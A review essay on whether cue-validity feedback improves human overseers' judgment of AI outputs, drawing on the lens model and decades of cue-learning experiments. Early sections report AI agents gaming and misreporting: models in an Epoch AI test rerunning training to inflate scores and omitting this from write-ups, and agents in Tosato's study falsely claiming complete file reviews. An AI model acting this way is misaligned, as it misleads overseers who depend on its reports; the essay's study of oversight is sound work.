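# Can Feedback on Predictive Cues Make Human Overseers Better Judges of AI Outputs?

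## The overseer's task and the lens model

In human oversight of AI, people called overseers judge an AI system's outputs and decide whether to accept, correct or reject them. Overseers rarely have the right answer to check against, so they infer whether an output is sound, mistaken or deceptive from features they can see, such as whether it cites a source, how long it is and how confident its wording is.

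Psychologists have studied this kind of inference since the 1950s by asking people to predict things like rain or a job candidate's success. Some of this research concerns feedback. An experimenter can tell people after each judgment whether they were right, or can tell them which features correlate with the truth and how strongly. Feedback about the features worked best in laboratory studies. But most of those studies long predate today's AI systems, and it is far from clear how much of the benefit would carry over to people who check AI outputs.

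### Who oversees AI, and what they cannot check

Many overseers are raters who read and score language models' answers, and developers train models on scores like these. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analyses PRISM, a public collection of such ratings in which 1,396 people scored 29,347 answers from 21 models. Up to four models answered a participant's opening question, and the participant scored each answer from 1 to 100. In a survey beforehand, participants rated the importance of factual and informative answers at 89 out of 100 on average. But a rater who asks about an unfamiliar subject doesn't already know the facts, and has to guess from the text which answer is factual.

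Other overseers review finished work. An AI agent, a system that carries out a long task by itself with tools such as a code editor, delivers a program or a research result with a report on what it did, and the overseer must decide whether to use the work. Still other overseers are professionals who take advice from an AI system but remain responsible for the decision, such as a doctor who receives a suggested diagnosis or an operator who identifies aircraft with an automated aid. *The impact of cognitive feedback on judgment performance* recreated the operator's situation in an experiment with aids of varying quality.

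All of these people could check more thoroughly than they do. The reviewer could redo the agent's work, but then there would be little point in delegating it. Sometimes the correct answer isn't known yet, as with a forecast, or checking takes more expertise than the overseer has.

In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI ran into the problem while testing whether AI can do AI research (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol each got 3,000 hours of graphics processor time, no internet access, and the job of inventing a new technique for the later stages of a language model's training. The benchmark was a method that human researchers had recently published and that neither model had seen. Judging by their write-ups, both models had made progress, but Fable 5's technique brought no improvement. Sol's achieved 35% of the human method's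 gain on a generous reading, and 15% once the reviewers allowed for how much it slowed training.

The scores were inflated because both models repeated nearly the same training run many times and kept the best result. Training runs vary by chance, so this can make a useless method look useful. Transcripts of their work show that both models had recognised it would falsely raise their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", a checkpoint being a saved state of the model in training. Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing and for some of the metrics, while Sol's left them out. Both write-ups explained their mechanisms in detail, although the mechanisms did little, and barely acknowledged the earlier work behind them. Owen and Bye found nothing directly untrue in either write-up, but the omissions were misleading. They leave open whether the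 cause was cheating, confusion or incoherence. They conclude that, in any of these cases, a human would have to check all such research carefully, which reduces the value of delegating it to AI.

Epoch's reviewers had the transcripts, time to examine them, and a known good result for comparison. A reviewer with only the write-up would have seen a detailed mechanism and an improved score. Two write-ups are far too few to establish which features of a write-up indicate an inflated result.

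They do not seem to be isolated cases, however. Tosato (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, had twelve models review files containing planted defects and compared each agent's final report with the transcript of its actions. In 67.9% of runs, the agent failed to read every file it was assigned. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, the final report was misleading, because it either claimed a complete review or did not disclose the gap. Together, these figures mean that about 55% of all runs ended in a misleading report. Agents that falsely claimed completeness also missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that read everything. So an agent's statement that it reviewed every file is poor evidence that it did, though a busy overseer would like to rely on it. The experiment comes close to an overseer's daily work, but it tested only the agents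 and included no human reviewers.

### The lens model in words

The usual way to describe this predicament comes from the psychologist Egon Brunswik. In the 1930s, many of his colleagues studied visual illusions. Kaufmann recounts in *Flesh on the bones* (2009) that Brunswik thought this misguided. He wanted to know how people and animals cope with natural surroundings, where cues are helpful but unreliable. In 1955, Kenneth Hammond applied the idea to clinical diagnosis, and it later spread to the study of judgment in general.

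The diagram of Brunswik's lens model has the fact a person wants to know on the left, the person's judgment on the right, and a column of observable features in the middle. Lines spread from the fact to the features and converge on the judgment, like light passing through a convex lens. The Brunswik Society (2025), a network of researchers in this tradition, calls the fact "distal", meaning that the person has no direct access to it and must infer it.

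In Kaufmann's example, a teacher estimates how well each pupil will read at the end of the year, as measured by a standardised test. The teacher has a profile of each pupil, with items such as present reading ability and the family's socio-economic status. No single item predicts the score with certainty, and some predict it better than others.

For an overseer of AI, the fact on the left is the ground truth, such as whether the answer is wrong, whether the agent read the files, or whether the new method works. Psychologists call this the criterion. A cue is any feature that the overseer can observe and that may be related to the ground truth. Cue validity is how strongly a cue is related to the ground truth, and cue use is how strongly it sways the overseer's judgment. Researchers usually express both as correlations, which range from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relation. *Reducing the Effect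 of Irrelevant Information with Cognitive Feedback* (Durbin, 1991) adopts definitions under which a cue's squared validity is an index of its diagnostic power, and irrelevant information is a cue with low validity.

A cue's validity is how well it predicts the truth, and its use is how much a judge relies on it. The two can differ, and people often trust the wrong cues. Because people's reports of how they weight cues are only partly accurate, researchers measure cue use by collecting many judgments and seeing which features predict them. Chen and colleagues did this with PRISM by comparing scores for answers to the same question. Answer length, formatting and refusal language were associated with the scores at least as strongly as text measures of the qualities in the survey were. These results cover only the right half of the lens, which is the judge's use of cues. The study did not compare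 the scores with a record of which answers were correct, so it does not show whether the raters were mistaken to favour those features.

Cues can also substitute for one another, which Brunswik called vicarious functioning. Pigeons navigate by the sun, but use the earth's magnetic field under thick cloud. Likewise, an overseer may judge one answer by its citation and another that has no citation by an arithmetic error. This flexibility is useful, but it makes it hard to say which cues an overseer uses, and the mathematics below captures only the overseer's average reliance on each cue.

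### The equation

In 1964 several researchers turned the picture into statistics, and Ledyard Tucker's version became standard. The procedure fits two formulas to the same set of cases. One predicts the ground truth from the cues, giving each cue the weight that works best. The other predicts the judge's verdicts from the same cues, with whatever weights describe that judge best. Both formulas are linear, meaning that they multiply each cue by its weight and add up the results. The lens model equation then breaks the judge's accuracy into parts:

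ra = G·Re·Rs + C·√(1−Re²)·√(1−Rs²)

The left side, ra, is the correlation between the judgments and the ground truth. The literature calls it achievement; accuracy will do.

Re, or predictability, measures how well the best linear weighting of the cues predicts the ground truth. It describes the task and does not depend on the judge's skill. Kaufmann points out that even the best teacher in the world may fail to predict reading scores if most of the variation comes from things outside the profile.

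G, called matching, is the correlation between the two formulas' predictions, so it measures how closely the judge's weighting of the cues agrees with the best weighting. A judge with G = 1 has the weights right but may still give bad verdicts by applying them inconsistently.

That last failing is inconsistency. It lowers Rs, which measures how well the judge's own formula predicts the judge's verdicts. Someone who penalizes a missing source in the morning but overlooks one after lunch has a low Rs.

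The second half of the equation covers what the two linear formulas miss. The term √(1−Re²) stands for the part of the truth that the formula for the truth misses, and √(1−Rs²) stands for the part of the judgments that the formula for the judge misses. C is the correlation between these two remainders. If a judge's departures from their own formula are noise, C is about zero and the second half drops out. C rises above zero when the judge knows something that the formulas do not contain. That may be a cue the researchers never listed, or a pattern that a weighted sum of cues cannot express, such as length being a bad sign only in answers to simple questions.

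Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, gathered these quantities from 78 papers covering 259 task environments and almost 320,000 judgments. Average accuracy was 0.55, with predictability at 0.79, matching at 0.81, consistency at 0.80 and C at 0.05. The small C suggests that the linear part of the equation accounts for nearly all of the accuracy, but this may not hold for AI oversight. Karelaia and Hogarth set C to zero for the many papers that did not report it, which was reasonable for artificial laboratory tasks. C averaged 0.13 when people had to find and read the cues themselves, compared with 0.03 when they received the cues as numbers. It averaged 0.17 for experts and 0.03 for novices. A programmer reviewing an agent's code is an expert who finds her own cues, so she may well be using information that a researcher's list would miss.

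Splitting accuracy into these parts is only useful if they can vary separately, and for the most part they can. Across all 259 environments, predictability was almost uncorrelated with matching (−0.01) and consistency (0.08), so people weighted the cues about as well in noisy tasks as in predictable ones. In field studies, however, consistency rose with predictability (a correlation of 0.52), so better cues may also make people's judgments more consistent outside the laboratory.

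### An invented overseer

The numbers in this example are invented to illustrate the equation. An overseer reads answers from an AI system and gives each a suspicion score from 0 to 100. Half the answers are wrong. The overseer has three cues, unrelated to one another: whether the claim is missing from the cited source, how long the answer is, and how confident its wording is.

Suppose only the citation helps predict whether an answer is correct. Half the answers cite a source that does not contain the claim, and 80% of these answers are wrong, compared with 20% of the rest. The citation therefore has a cue validity of 0.60. Length and confident wording have a validity of zero, so the three cues together predict the truth no better than the citation alone, and Re is 0.60.

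The overseer does not know this. A bad citation makes the overseer somewhat suspicious (cue use of 0.40), but long or confident answers are reassuring (−0.49 each). Matching is therefore G = 0.50, and consistency is Rs = 0.80. If C is zero, accuracy is 0.50 × 0.60 × 0.80 = 0.24. An overseer who rejected half the answers outright and whose verdicts correlated 0.24 with the truth would be right 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

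| Stage | Use of bad citation | Use of length | Use of confident wording | G | Rs | Accuracy (ra) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.40 | −0.49 | −0.49 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.24 |
| With better weights | 0.72 | −0.25 | −0.25 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.43 |
| With better weights, applied perfectly steadily | 0.90 | −0.31 | −0.31 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.54 |
| With the best weights, applied perfectly steadily | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.60 |

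Telling the overseer how well each cue predicts whether an answer is correct raises matching to 0.90. Accuracy rises from 0.24 to 0.43, the largest single gain in the table. Perfect consistency raises it to 0.54, and if the overseer also stops relying on length and wording entirely, it reaches 0.60. Matching (G) and consistency (Rs) are correlations and cannot exceed 1, so for a judge who only adds up these cues, accuracy cannot exceed Re. No feedback about the three cues will lift such an overseer above 0.60, which corresponds to being right 80% of the time. One in five wrong answers has a citation that checks out, and nobody could tell those answers from correct ones using these cues alone, so further improvement requires a new cue.

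Now suppose the overseer knows the subject and occasionally spots an impossible date, which is not on the list of cues, and that this raises C to 0.30. The second half of the equation then adds 0.30 × 0.80 × 0.60, or 0.14, both before and after the weights improve. This raises accuracy at the second stage from 0.43 to 0.58. If the overseer then becomes perfectly consistent (Rs = 1), the second half of the equation is zero and accuracy falls to 0.54, because an overseer who strictly follows the listed cues no longer looks for impossible dates. Training people to apply a checklist mechanically therefore helps when their departures from it are noise, but may hurt when those departures reflect knowledge.

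ra does not measure how readily an overseer rejects answers. If an overseer rated every answer twenty points more suspicious, ra would stay the same, but any fixed cut-off for rejection would catch many more answers, including sound ones. We therefore need two more terms. Sensitivity is the ability to tell flawed outputs from sound ones, separate from any tendency to favour one verdict. The response threshold is how much evidence an overseer needs before calling an output flawed. An overseer who rejects everything catches every flaw but has no sensitivity, because they reject every sound output too.

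### Kinds of feedback, and a confusing name

The invented overseer could hear quite different things after a day's work.

| Kind of feedback | What the overseer would hear | Name in the literature |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome feedback | "You gave this answer a low suspicion score, and it was wrong." | Outcome feedback |
| Cue-validity feedback | "Of the answers with a bad citation, 80% are wrong. Length and confident wording tell you nothing." | Task information |
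| Policy feedback | "Long and confident answers reassure you, and bad citations worry you only somewhat." | Cognitive information |
| Comparison of one's own judgment with the truth | "Your weights agree with the best ones at 0.50, and your scores correlate with the truth at 0.24." | Functional validity information |

Outcome feedback is the most natural of these, and it leaves all the inference to the overseer. It can also mislead in individual cases. In the example, one bad citation in five appears in an answer that is still right, so an overseer who follows the best possible rule will keep hearing that a verdict was wrong, and may drop the rule. Cue-validity feedback directly gives the overseer the relation between each cue and the outcome. Policy feedback describes the overseer's habits, and helps only someone who already has an idea of what better habits would be. Functional validity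 information shows how far off the overseer is, but not necessarily which way to adjust.

In experiments, these messages can be quite bare. Castellan (1972), in *The Effect of Different Types of Feedback in Multiple-Cue Probability Learning*, gave people outcome feedback on every trial and occasionally interrupted with another message. Depending on the group, this message might contain the percentage of correct responses, coefficients for the validity of each cue, or coefficients for the person's use of each cue. Balzer, Sulsky and colleagues (1992), in *Task information, cognitive information, or functional validity information*, had 133 undergraduates predict how many games baseball teams would win. A week later, the students received one of several combinations of feedback, or none, and made the predictions again, so the researchers could separate the effects of the feedback components.

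The kinds of feedback differ in what they require from the provider, and for AI oversight this may matter as much as how well they teach. Outcome feedback requires the ground truth for every case the overseer learns from, at the time of learning. Cue-validity feedback requires the ground truth only for a sample of cases worked through beforehand, as Epoch's reviewers and Tosato laboriously did. The same feedback can then be given to any number of overseers for as long as the cues remain valid. Policy feedback requires only a record of the overseer's verdicts, without any ground truth.

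The studies define "cognitive feedback" differently. Balzer and colleagues and Durbin use the term for everything in the table except outcome feedback, and the Brunswik Society (2022) also applies it to both the person's thinking and the task. Karelaia and Hogarth use it only for policy feedback. Durbin reports that people did better with cognitive feedback, while Karelaia and Hogarth find no evidence that it helps. These findings need not contradict each other, because the feedback in Durbin's experiment included a committee's decision policy as well as the participant's own. The aircraft experiment extends the term further, to lens-model information about the judgments of an automated aid.

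## Which kinds of feedback improve judgment in the laboratory

Most of what psychologists know about these kinds of feedback comes from a laboratory task called multiple-cue probability learning. In each case, participants look at a few cues, then predict a number or choose between two events. *Annotated Bibliography of Cue Probability Learning Studies* (Holzworth, 1999) lists 315 works on this task and its single-cue version. On the whole, they found more benefit from telling people which cues matter than from telling them the right answer each time. Their findings are much less consistent on the size of this advantage, and some found none.

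### The standard experiment

The task can be very simple. Holzworth describes a 1965 study in which Todd and Hammond gave 72 students at the University of Colorado a series of cards, each showing a circle with a line across it and a pointer on its edge. The students used three cues, the size of the circle and the positions of the line and the pointer, to estimate a number on the back of each card.

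The experimenter makes up that number in advance, usually by multiplying each cue by a weight, adding up the results, and then adding a random amount. *Learning From Feedback* (Hogarth, Gibbs and colleagues, 1991) used one cue and set the number to twenty times the cue, minus 1,020, plus a random error. A larger random part lowers the predictability (Re), so experimenters can make the task as noisy as they like. They also know the best weights exactly, which nobody does for AI-written reports.

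A typical learning experiment has about a hundred trials. Researchers divide these into blocks of 20 or 25 and calculate accuracy, matching and consistency for each block to see how they change. Outcome feedback follows every trial, while the other kinds usually come between blocks.

People can do well with outcome feedback alone. Peterson, Hammond and Summers (1965) gave 57 people 200 trials with three cues, whose best weights were 0.50, 0.33 and 0.17. According to Holzworth, the participants' own weights were about 0.41, 0.33 and 0.21, and their accuracy was 0.73, when the best possible was 0.83. Their consistency was 0.90, and their judgments correlated 0.85 with the best formula's predictions. That correlation equals matching multiplied by consistency, so matching must have been about 0.94. The participants therefore lost more accuracy by applying their weights inconsistently than by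 having slightly wrong weights.

Fairly small changes make the task much harder. In 1973 Castellan gave 595 students 400 trials with yes-or-no cues, some of them irrelevant. The irrelevant cues lowered performance, and practice reduced the harm but never eliminated it. Schmitt and Dudycha (1975) used cues for which a higher value meant a lower answer, and found that students did not learn those tasks at all. But people could use such cues immediately when Sniezek, Dudycha and Schmitt (1978) explained them in detail. Holzworth summarises these three results, which concern cues like those in AI outputs. Much of what an overseer sees in an answer is irrelevant to whether it is right, and a feature that most people take for a good sign, such as a confident tone, may be associated with errors.

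### Why right answers teach slowly

Even a judge with the best weights will sometimes be wrong, as the bad-citation example showed, and should ignore those errors. But an error caused by noise looks just like one caused by bad weights. At the invented overseer's Re of 0.60, the cues leave 64% of the variation in the truth unexplained (1 − 0.60²), so there is a lot of noise.

A judge who is still learning the weights has a related difficulty, because worthless cues can look valid by chance. Even if the judge recorded every case and calculated correlations, about one worthless cue in twenty would appear to have a validity beyond ±0.40 after 25 cases. After 100 cases, about one in twenty would still appear to have a validity beyond roughly ±0.20. Participants in these experiments keep no such records, and they have to follow several cues at once.

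Niu and Harvey (2022), in *Outcome feedback reduces over-forecasting of inflation and overconfidence in forecasts*, review two explanations of why outcome feedback so often fails. The psychologist Berndt Brehmer argued in 1980 that people lack the mental capacity for tasks that involve chance. Todd and Hammond had earlier blamed the feedback, because learning that a judgment was wrong does not show the judge which cue to weight differently. Niu and Harvey favour this second explanation because people learn faster when the cues are other people's estimates of the answer. Once the answer arrives, the judge can see which adviser was closest, and so whom to trust more next time. By this reasoning, outcome feedback should be more useful to an overseer who compares several AI systems' estimates of one quantity than to one who must work out whether the citation or the wording should have revealed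 that an answer was bad.

But when Brehmer and Kuylenstierna (1978) told students that the task involved chance, the students did not adopt statistical strategies. When told to use such strategies, they did no better. Two years earlier, the same researchers had found that participants did worse if they were told how much error to expect even from the best strategy. Holzworth reports both results. So it may not be enough to warn overseers that a good rule will sometimes give the wrong verdict.

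Judges who respond to noise keep changing their rule, which lowers their consistency. In two experiments with a total of 160 students, Schmitt, Coyle and King (1976) gave or withheld outcome, cue-validity and policy feedback in every combination. Outcome feedback lowered consistency, and cue-validity feedback improved matching. In their first experiment, Holzworth and Doherty (1976) added three other forms of feedback to outcome feedback and found no difference between them. In their second, they left out the outcome feedback, and consistency rose sharply and accuracy rose with it. Holzworth's bibliography lists both experiments.

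Howson's 1977 dissertation, which Holzworth also summarises, gives the most direct evidence that noise in the feedback is what harms judgment. Everyone received complete instructions about the task. One group then continued without feedback, another received the formula's answer before the random part was added, and a third received the usual noisy answer. People did best with the noise-free answers and worst with the noisy ones. When Howson switched some people from no feedback to noisy answers, their performance fell, but they believed it had risen. Those who lost their feedback improved but thought they were getting worse. An organisation that asks its overseers whether outcome feedback is helping them could therefore get the wrong answer.

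Outside the laboratory, the answer given as feedback may be wrong. A second reviewer can miss the same bug, or a user can complain about a correct answer. Connolly and Miklausich (1973) added this kind of error to feedback at three levels. According to Holzworth, people performed worse when the feedback contained more error, mainly because they applied what they knew less consistently.

Higher stakes don't necessarily improve judgment. Hogarth and colleagues point out that an outcome reflects both how the task works and how well the person is doing, and that people can easily confuse the two. They scored each decision as 500 points minus a penalty, which was the squared error multiplied by a severity factor. An error of 50 earned 475 points when the factor was 0.01, and lost 750 when it was 0.50. Across five experiments, people did best at intermediate severity, and incentives helped under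 lenient scoring but not under severe scoring. Hogarth and colleagues suggest that bad scores lead people to keep switching strategies, and that most of the alternatives are worse. They also cite Arkes, Dawes and Christensen (1986), who gave participants a rule that would have made them right 70% of the time. Participants offered a reward were more willing to abandon the rule, and did worse than those offered none. An overseer who is penalized heavily for every missed flaw may well be tempted to abandon a useful rule too.

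Outcome feedback can correct some faults in judgment. In two experiments, Niu and Harvey had people forecast inflation from the real records of anonymised countries. Unlike in multiple-cue learning, the forecasters continued a series of past values instead of weighing separate cues. Without feedback, they forecast too high and were overconfident. Feedback reduced both faults, and the improvement lasted after the feedback stopped, but more frequent feedback did not reduce them further. Feedback after every judgment also made the forecasts more erratic, by enough to cancel the gain, so overall error did not clearly fall. Similarly, a reviewer of AI outputs might learn from outcomes that they accept too much, and become more suspicious of all answers without getting better at picking out the flawed ones.

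### Telling people which cues matter

Hammond, Summers and Deane (1973) tested this with thirty students in three conditions. One group learned the right answer after every trial (outcome feedback), another received information about how the cues related to the answer, and a third received both. In Holzworth's summary, outcome feedback was unnecessary for improvement and also impeded it. Thirty students is a small sample for such a strong conclusion, but Todd and Hammond had found something similar with their cards. Students who could compare their own reliance on each cue with its validity did better than students who heard the right answers, and adding the right answers did not help further.

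But Todd and Hammond's feedback described both the task and the judge, so the improvement could have come from either part. Newton (1965) asked judges to predict students' grades and varied which parts of the feedback they received. Judges improved significantly in the three conditions that included cue validities. Nystedt and Magnusson (1973) had twelve judges assess thirty students from five test results. Cue validities again improved predictions, but information about the judges' own habits added nothing. Holzworth describes both studies.

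Balzer, Doherty and O'Connor reviewed this literature in 1989. They divided the package into cue-validity feedback, policy feedback and a comparison of the judge with the truth (see the table above), and concluded that cue-validity feedback was probably responsible for the gains. Balzer and colleagues tested this in the 1992 baseball experiment. When the students returned after a week, one group received only cue-validity feedback, another received only policy feedback, a third received both, a fourth received all three parts, and a fifth received no feedback. Every group given cue-validity feedback predicted better than the group given none. Students given only policy feedback did no better than those given none, and neither combination beat cue-validity feedback alone.

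However, when Balzer and colleagues asked the students how understandable and helpful they had found the feedback, the answers did not differ between groups.

Two years later, Balzer, Hammer and colleagues (1994) replicated the study with 323 students and the same baseball task in *Effects of cognitive feedback components, display format, and elaboration on performance*. They also varied whether the feedback came as text and numbers or as graphs, and whether it included extra elaboration. Cue-validity feedback was again necessary for improvement. The format and the elaboration made little difference, though this may hold only for messages as short as these.

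In both baseball experiments the students made their second set of predictions right after the feedback, so the results don't show how long the benefit lasts. Brehmer and Lindberg (1973) found no forgetting over a week among 144 students, which is some reason for optimism. But those students had learned a single cue, and nothing in Holzworth's summary suggests that they made other judgments that week, as a working overseer would.

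Policy feedback seems to have helped in one study when combined with cue-validity feedback, although it looks useless in the other experiments. Youmans and Stone (2005), in *To thy own self be true*, asked people to judge the incomes of respondents to the General Social Survey, a large American survey, before and after receiving feedback. Some scenarios included irrelevant details that could dilute the effect of the useful ones. Cue-validity feedback improved accuracy, mainly by making people's judgments less widely spread and more consistent. Policy feedback alone had little effect, but the two together produced the largest gains of any condition.

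This would make sense if policy feedback helps only people who know what better habits would be, but then the combination should also have done best in the baseball experiments, and it didn't. Schmitt, Coyle and King found that it helped only when the task was highly predictable. Steinmann (1976), also in Holzworth's list, taught 24 students three tasks of differing complexity and found no benefit from adding information about their own performance. So far the case for policy feedback rests on a few experiments, and there is no agreed account of when it works.

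Youmans and Stone found that cue-validity feedback also made judgments steadier, although its obvious purpose is to correct the weights people give to cues. People who know which cues matter apparently stop experimenting. Part of the gain came from the reduced spread of judgments, which the correlation used in the lens model equation would not reflect. Someone whose income estimates swing between extremes can halve the swings and be much closer to the truth on average, while the correlation stays the same.

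The published version of Castellan's experiment with occasional messages, described earlier, had 972 students, who each completed 300 trials. Holzworth reports that no kind of message improved performance beyond outcome feedback alone, and that every kind except the percentage of correct responses made it worse, including the one that gave the cue validities. This result is discouraging for AI oversight because Castellan's participants saw yes-or-no cues and chose between two events, a task closer to judging an output "flawed" or "sound" than estimating baseball wins is.

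*The effectiveness of feedback in multiple-cue probability learning* addresses this puzzle with three experiments on such yes-or-no tasks. Additional feedback helped when it let participants work out a cue's polarity, meaning which of the two events the cue points to. A coefficient of 0.60 alone may not convey polarity when the cue is a category such as red or blue, which lacks the obvious direction of a cue like line length. Overseers can easily be told a cue's polarity in a sentence such as "answers with a missing citation are more often wrong."

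Overlapping cues are harder to deal with. If answers with a missing citation also tend to be vague, vagueness will correlate with errors even if it adds nothing once the overseer has checked the citation. A list of correlations will therefore make vagueness look more useful than it is. A list of the best weights avoids this problem, but people may find it hard to believe that a cue that visibly goes with errors deserves a low weight. Schmitt, Coyle and Saari (1977) tested 160 students on a task with strongly overlapping cues and gave each student either the weights, the correlations, the products of the two, or no information about the cues. According to Holzworth, the students given no information matched the task best. The features of an AI output probably overlap a good deal too, so accurate figures about them could still mislead overseers.

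### Fifty years of studies taken together

Individual experiments with thirty or a hundred students can support almost any conclusion, so the pooled results matter. Karelaia and Hogarth identified about 200 works that might contain lens-model figures and kept the 78 that reported all or nearly all of them. They excluded studies that had no record of the truth or that analysed groups instead of individual judges. On average, an environment had 19 judges who made 88 judgments each. Because few papers reported results for individuals, the analysis uses averages for each environment.

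Karelaia and Hogarth measured learning by comparing the first block of trials with the last. Their main measure was G·Rs, matching multiplied by consistency, which reflects the judge's contribution but not the predictability of the task. On average, G·Rs rose by 0.20 from 0.51, and accuracy rose by 0.18 from 0.41. The table shows how the results on G·Rs differ by kind of feedback. The last column is the sum of the two before it.

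| Feedback | Environments | G·Rs in first block | Average gain | Approximate level at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.77 |
| Outcome | 92 | 0.53 | 0.17 | 0.70 |
| Policy | 25 | 0.48 | 0.25 | 0.73 |
| Cue-validity | 19 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.70 |

Cue-validity feedback has the largest gain, but people who received it began far below the others, with more room to improve, and finished no higher. People without feedback gained 0.28 from practice alone, more than those who were told the right answers. The comparison is also weak because the groups are small, apart from the one with outcome feedback. The groups overlap, since their counts add up to more than the total of 131 environments, and the tasks differed in many other ways.

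To allow for such differences, Karelaia and Hogarth used regressions to estimate the effect of each kind of feedback while holding constant factors such as the starting level, the number of cues and the number of trials. Cue-validity feedback still raised G·Rs by 0.08 to 0.12, depending on the method. They found no sign that outcome or policy feedback helped.

In the same regressions, no kind of feedback had a significant effect on accuracy, which is what an employer of overseers cares about. This doesn't quite contradict the result for G·Rs. If C is zero, the gain in accuracy equals the gain in G·Rs multiplied by Re, which averaged 0.82 in the learning environments, so the expected improvement is 0.07 to 0.10. An effect of that size could easily go undetected among 98 environments of varying predictability. It is still a modest benefit, much smaller than the rise from 0.24 to 0.43 in the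 invented example, where the overseer started with badly wrong weights and corrected most of the mistake at once.

These figures come from the 2007 working paper. The 2008 article covers a slightly different collection, with 249 environments from 86 papers, and Karelaia and Hogarth again conclude that information about the task is the most effective feedback. That ranking seems safe, but the exact effect sizes are less so. The statistical tests require the environments to be a random sample, which Karelaia and Hogarth call "patently a false assumption".

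The tasks in the collection also look little like AI oversight. Of the 256 environments with a known number of cues, 159 had only two or three. Only 8% of the laboratory learning studies had strongly overlapping cues, though overlapping cues are normal in real settings. In a preliminary analysis, Karelaia and Hogarth found that cue-validity feedback was more likely to help when cues overlapped, but they had too little data for a full analysis. Their finding also does not fit well with the experiment by Schmitt, Coyle and Saari.

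Overseers usually have to find the cues in a long text or a program, whereas most participants in these experiments were given them. In the 13 environments where people had to work out the cues, G·Rs rose by 0.47, compared with 0.17 elsewhere. But these people started at only 0.08 and had, on average, twice as many trials. At most, the larger gain suggests that people who start with almost no skill at reading the material can improve a lot.

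### When right answers are enough

Outcome feedback can work in simple tasks, which matters because it is the feedback overseers are most likely to receive anyway. According to Niu and Harvey, people can learn from it when there are about two or three cues, each with a straight-line relation to the answer. With more cues or more complicated relations, many studies found no learning from outcomes. Lindell (1976), in Holzworth's list, compared several tasks and found that feedback about the cues had an advantage even in the simpler ones, and the greatest advantage in the most complex.

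Hirst, Luckett and Trotman (1999), in *Effects of Feedback and Task Predictability on Task Learning and Judgment Accuracy*, found that outcome feedback improved accuracy at both high and medium predictability, although one would expect it to work better in more predictable tasks, where there is less noise to mislead judges. People learned more about the task without becoming less consistent. Hirst and colleagues suggest that the harm psychologists have found from such feedback may be limited in accounting, where judges have experience with the task. An experienced programmer who reviews an agent's code might benefit for the same reason.

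An earlier experiment, Goldsberry's *The Effects of Feedback and Predictability of Human Judgment* (1984), points the other way. It compared outcome feedback with feedback about people's responses, such as the direction of their errors, at three levels of predictability. Outcome feedback was worse at all three, and the gap grew as the task became more predictable. When Goldsberry tried to give every group equal information about the task, people without feedback did as well as the others or better. Participants did even worse when they didn't have to remember earlier outcomes, so poor memory cannot be the whole reason people learn so little from outcomes.

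What people already believe about the cues may explain some of these disagreements. In an experiment by Muchinsky and Dudycha (1975), students did better when the cue and criterion were labelled "average monthly debt" and "credit score" rather than "Cue 1" and "criterion". Adelman (1981) reports in *The influence of formal, substantive, and contextual task properties* that when a task's content gave no hint of how the cues related to the answer, feedback about the cues beat outcome feedback, even if the cues predicted the answer perfectly. According to Holzworth's summary of Adelman's 1977 dissertation, people did as well with outcome feedback as with feedback about the cues when the content suggested the true relations. When it suggested false ones, feedback about the cues lost its advantage and regained it only after the experimenter took steps to motivate the participants.

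That last case is the one to worry about in overseeing AI, because everyone already has opinions about what a good answer from a language model looks like. An overseer might believe, for example, that careful formatting is a sign of careful work. If formatting turns out to predict nothing, this is the same kind of false belief, and simply telling the overseer the correct validities may not work. Most of the laboratory evidence in favour of cue-validity feedback comes from tasks in which people had weaker beliefs to overcome.

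Outcome feedback is hard to learn from partly because, in the standard experiment, learners cannot control the order of the cases, so the useful comparisons are scattered. Lindberg and Brehmer (1977) let students choose which cue combinations to see outcomes for. The students examined one cue at a time, and they found better rules and applied them more consistently, although not perfectly. Overseers with access to a file of checked answers could do the same, for example by calling up twenty answers that are similar in length and tone but differ in whether the source supports the claim.

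The order of training may matter too. In an experiment described by Holzworth, Steinmann (1974) gave only eight students feedback about both the task and their own performance. Those students later made better use of feedback that gave only the correct answers. If the result holds up, it would be a reason to teach overseers the cues first and give them the right answers afterwards, when they have a rule to test.

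Outcome feedback will also eventually reveal that a cue has stopped working, whereas an overseer given a table of last year's validities will keep relying on the wrong feature until somebody measures them again. Most of these experiments could not show this advantage, because their cue validities never changed. In another study from 1965, Peterson, Hammond and Summers showed 29 nurses three cues with weights of two thirds, one third and zero, and after 100 trials reversed the order of the weights without changing the cues themselves. The nurses had ranked the cues correctly within the first 20 trials, but after the reversal they did not get the order right until the third block of 20. Castellan and Swaine (1977) changed the validities on each of five successive days. People adapted faster as the days went by, and overall accuracy did not differ between those who received outcomes and those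 who received cue validities. In both studies, which Holzworth reports, the experimenters decided when the validities changed, and nobody was adjusting the cues to win the judge's approval.

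## Finding cues that predict flawed AI outputs

An experimenter can set cue validities in the laboratory, but for AI outputs someone has to measure them before overseers can receive feedback on them. Measuring them requires a collection of outputs already known to be sound or flawed, and such collections are scarcest for the work that overseers find hardest to check.

### How to make a cue list

To find cues that predict a flaw, a team collects outputs whose ground truth it knows, records every feature that might matter, and calculates how strongly each one correlates with the flaw. It then tests the promising features on outputs it didn't use to choose them, and describes those that still predict the flaw in words that an overseer can apply.

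A team that measures dozens of features will probably find one or two worthless ones that seem to predict flaws by chance. Without a test on fresh outputs, the team would put them on its list of cues.

In *Why is "Chicago" Predictive of Deceptive Reviews?*, Qu, Guo and Wang (2025) applied the whole procedure to 1,600 reviews of Chicago hotels, half written by travellers who had stayed there and half made up by paid crowd workers. They trained a simple classifier on word frequencies ten times, leaving out a different tenth of the reviews each time, and kept only the words that were predictive every time. This left 16 words that pointed to a genuine review and 14 to a fake.

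A person can do little with such words. "Chicago", "husband" and "towels" predicted a fake review, and "bathroom", "small" and "river" predicted a genuine one. So Qu and colleagues gave the words to language models and asked what writing habits might explain them. This produced nine descriptions, such as that fake reviews emphasize place and brand names and that genuine ones describe specific, checkable features of the room.

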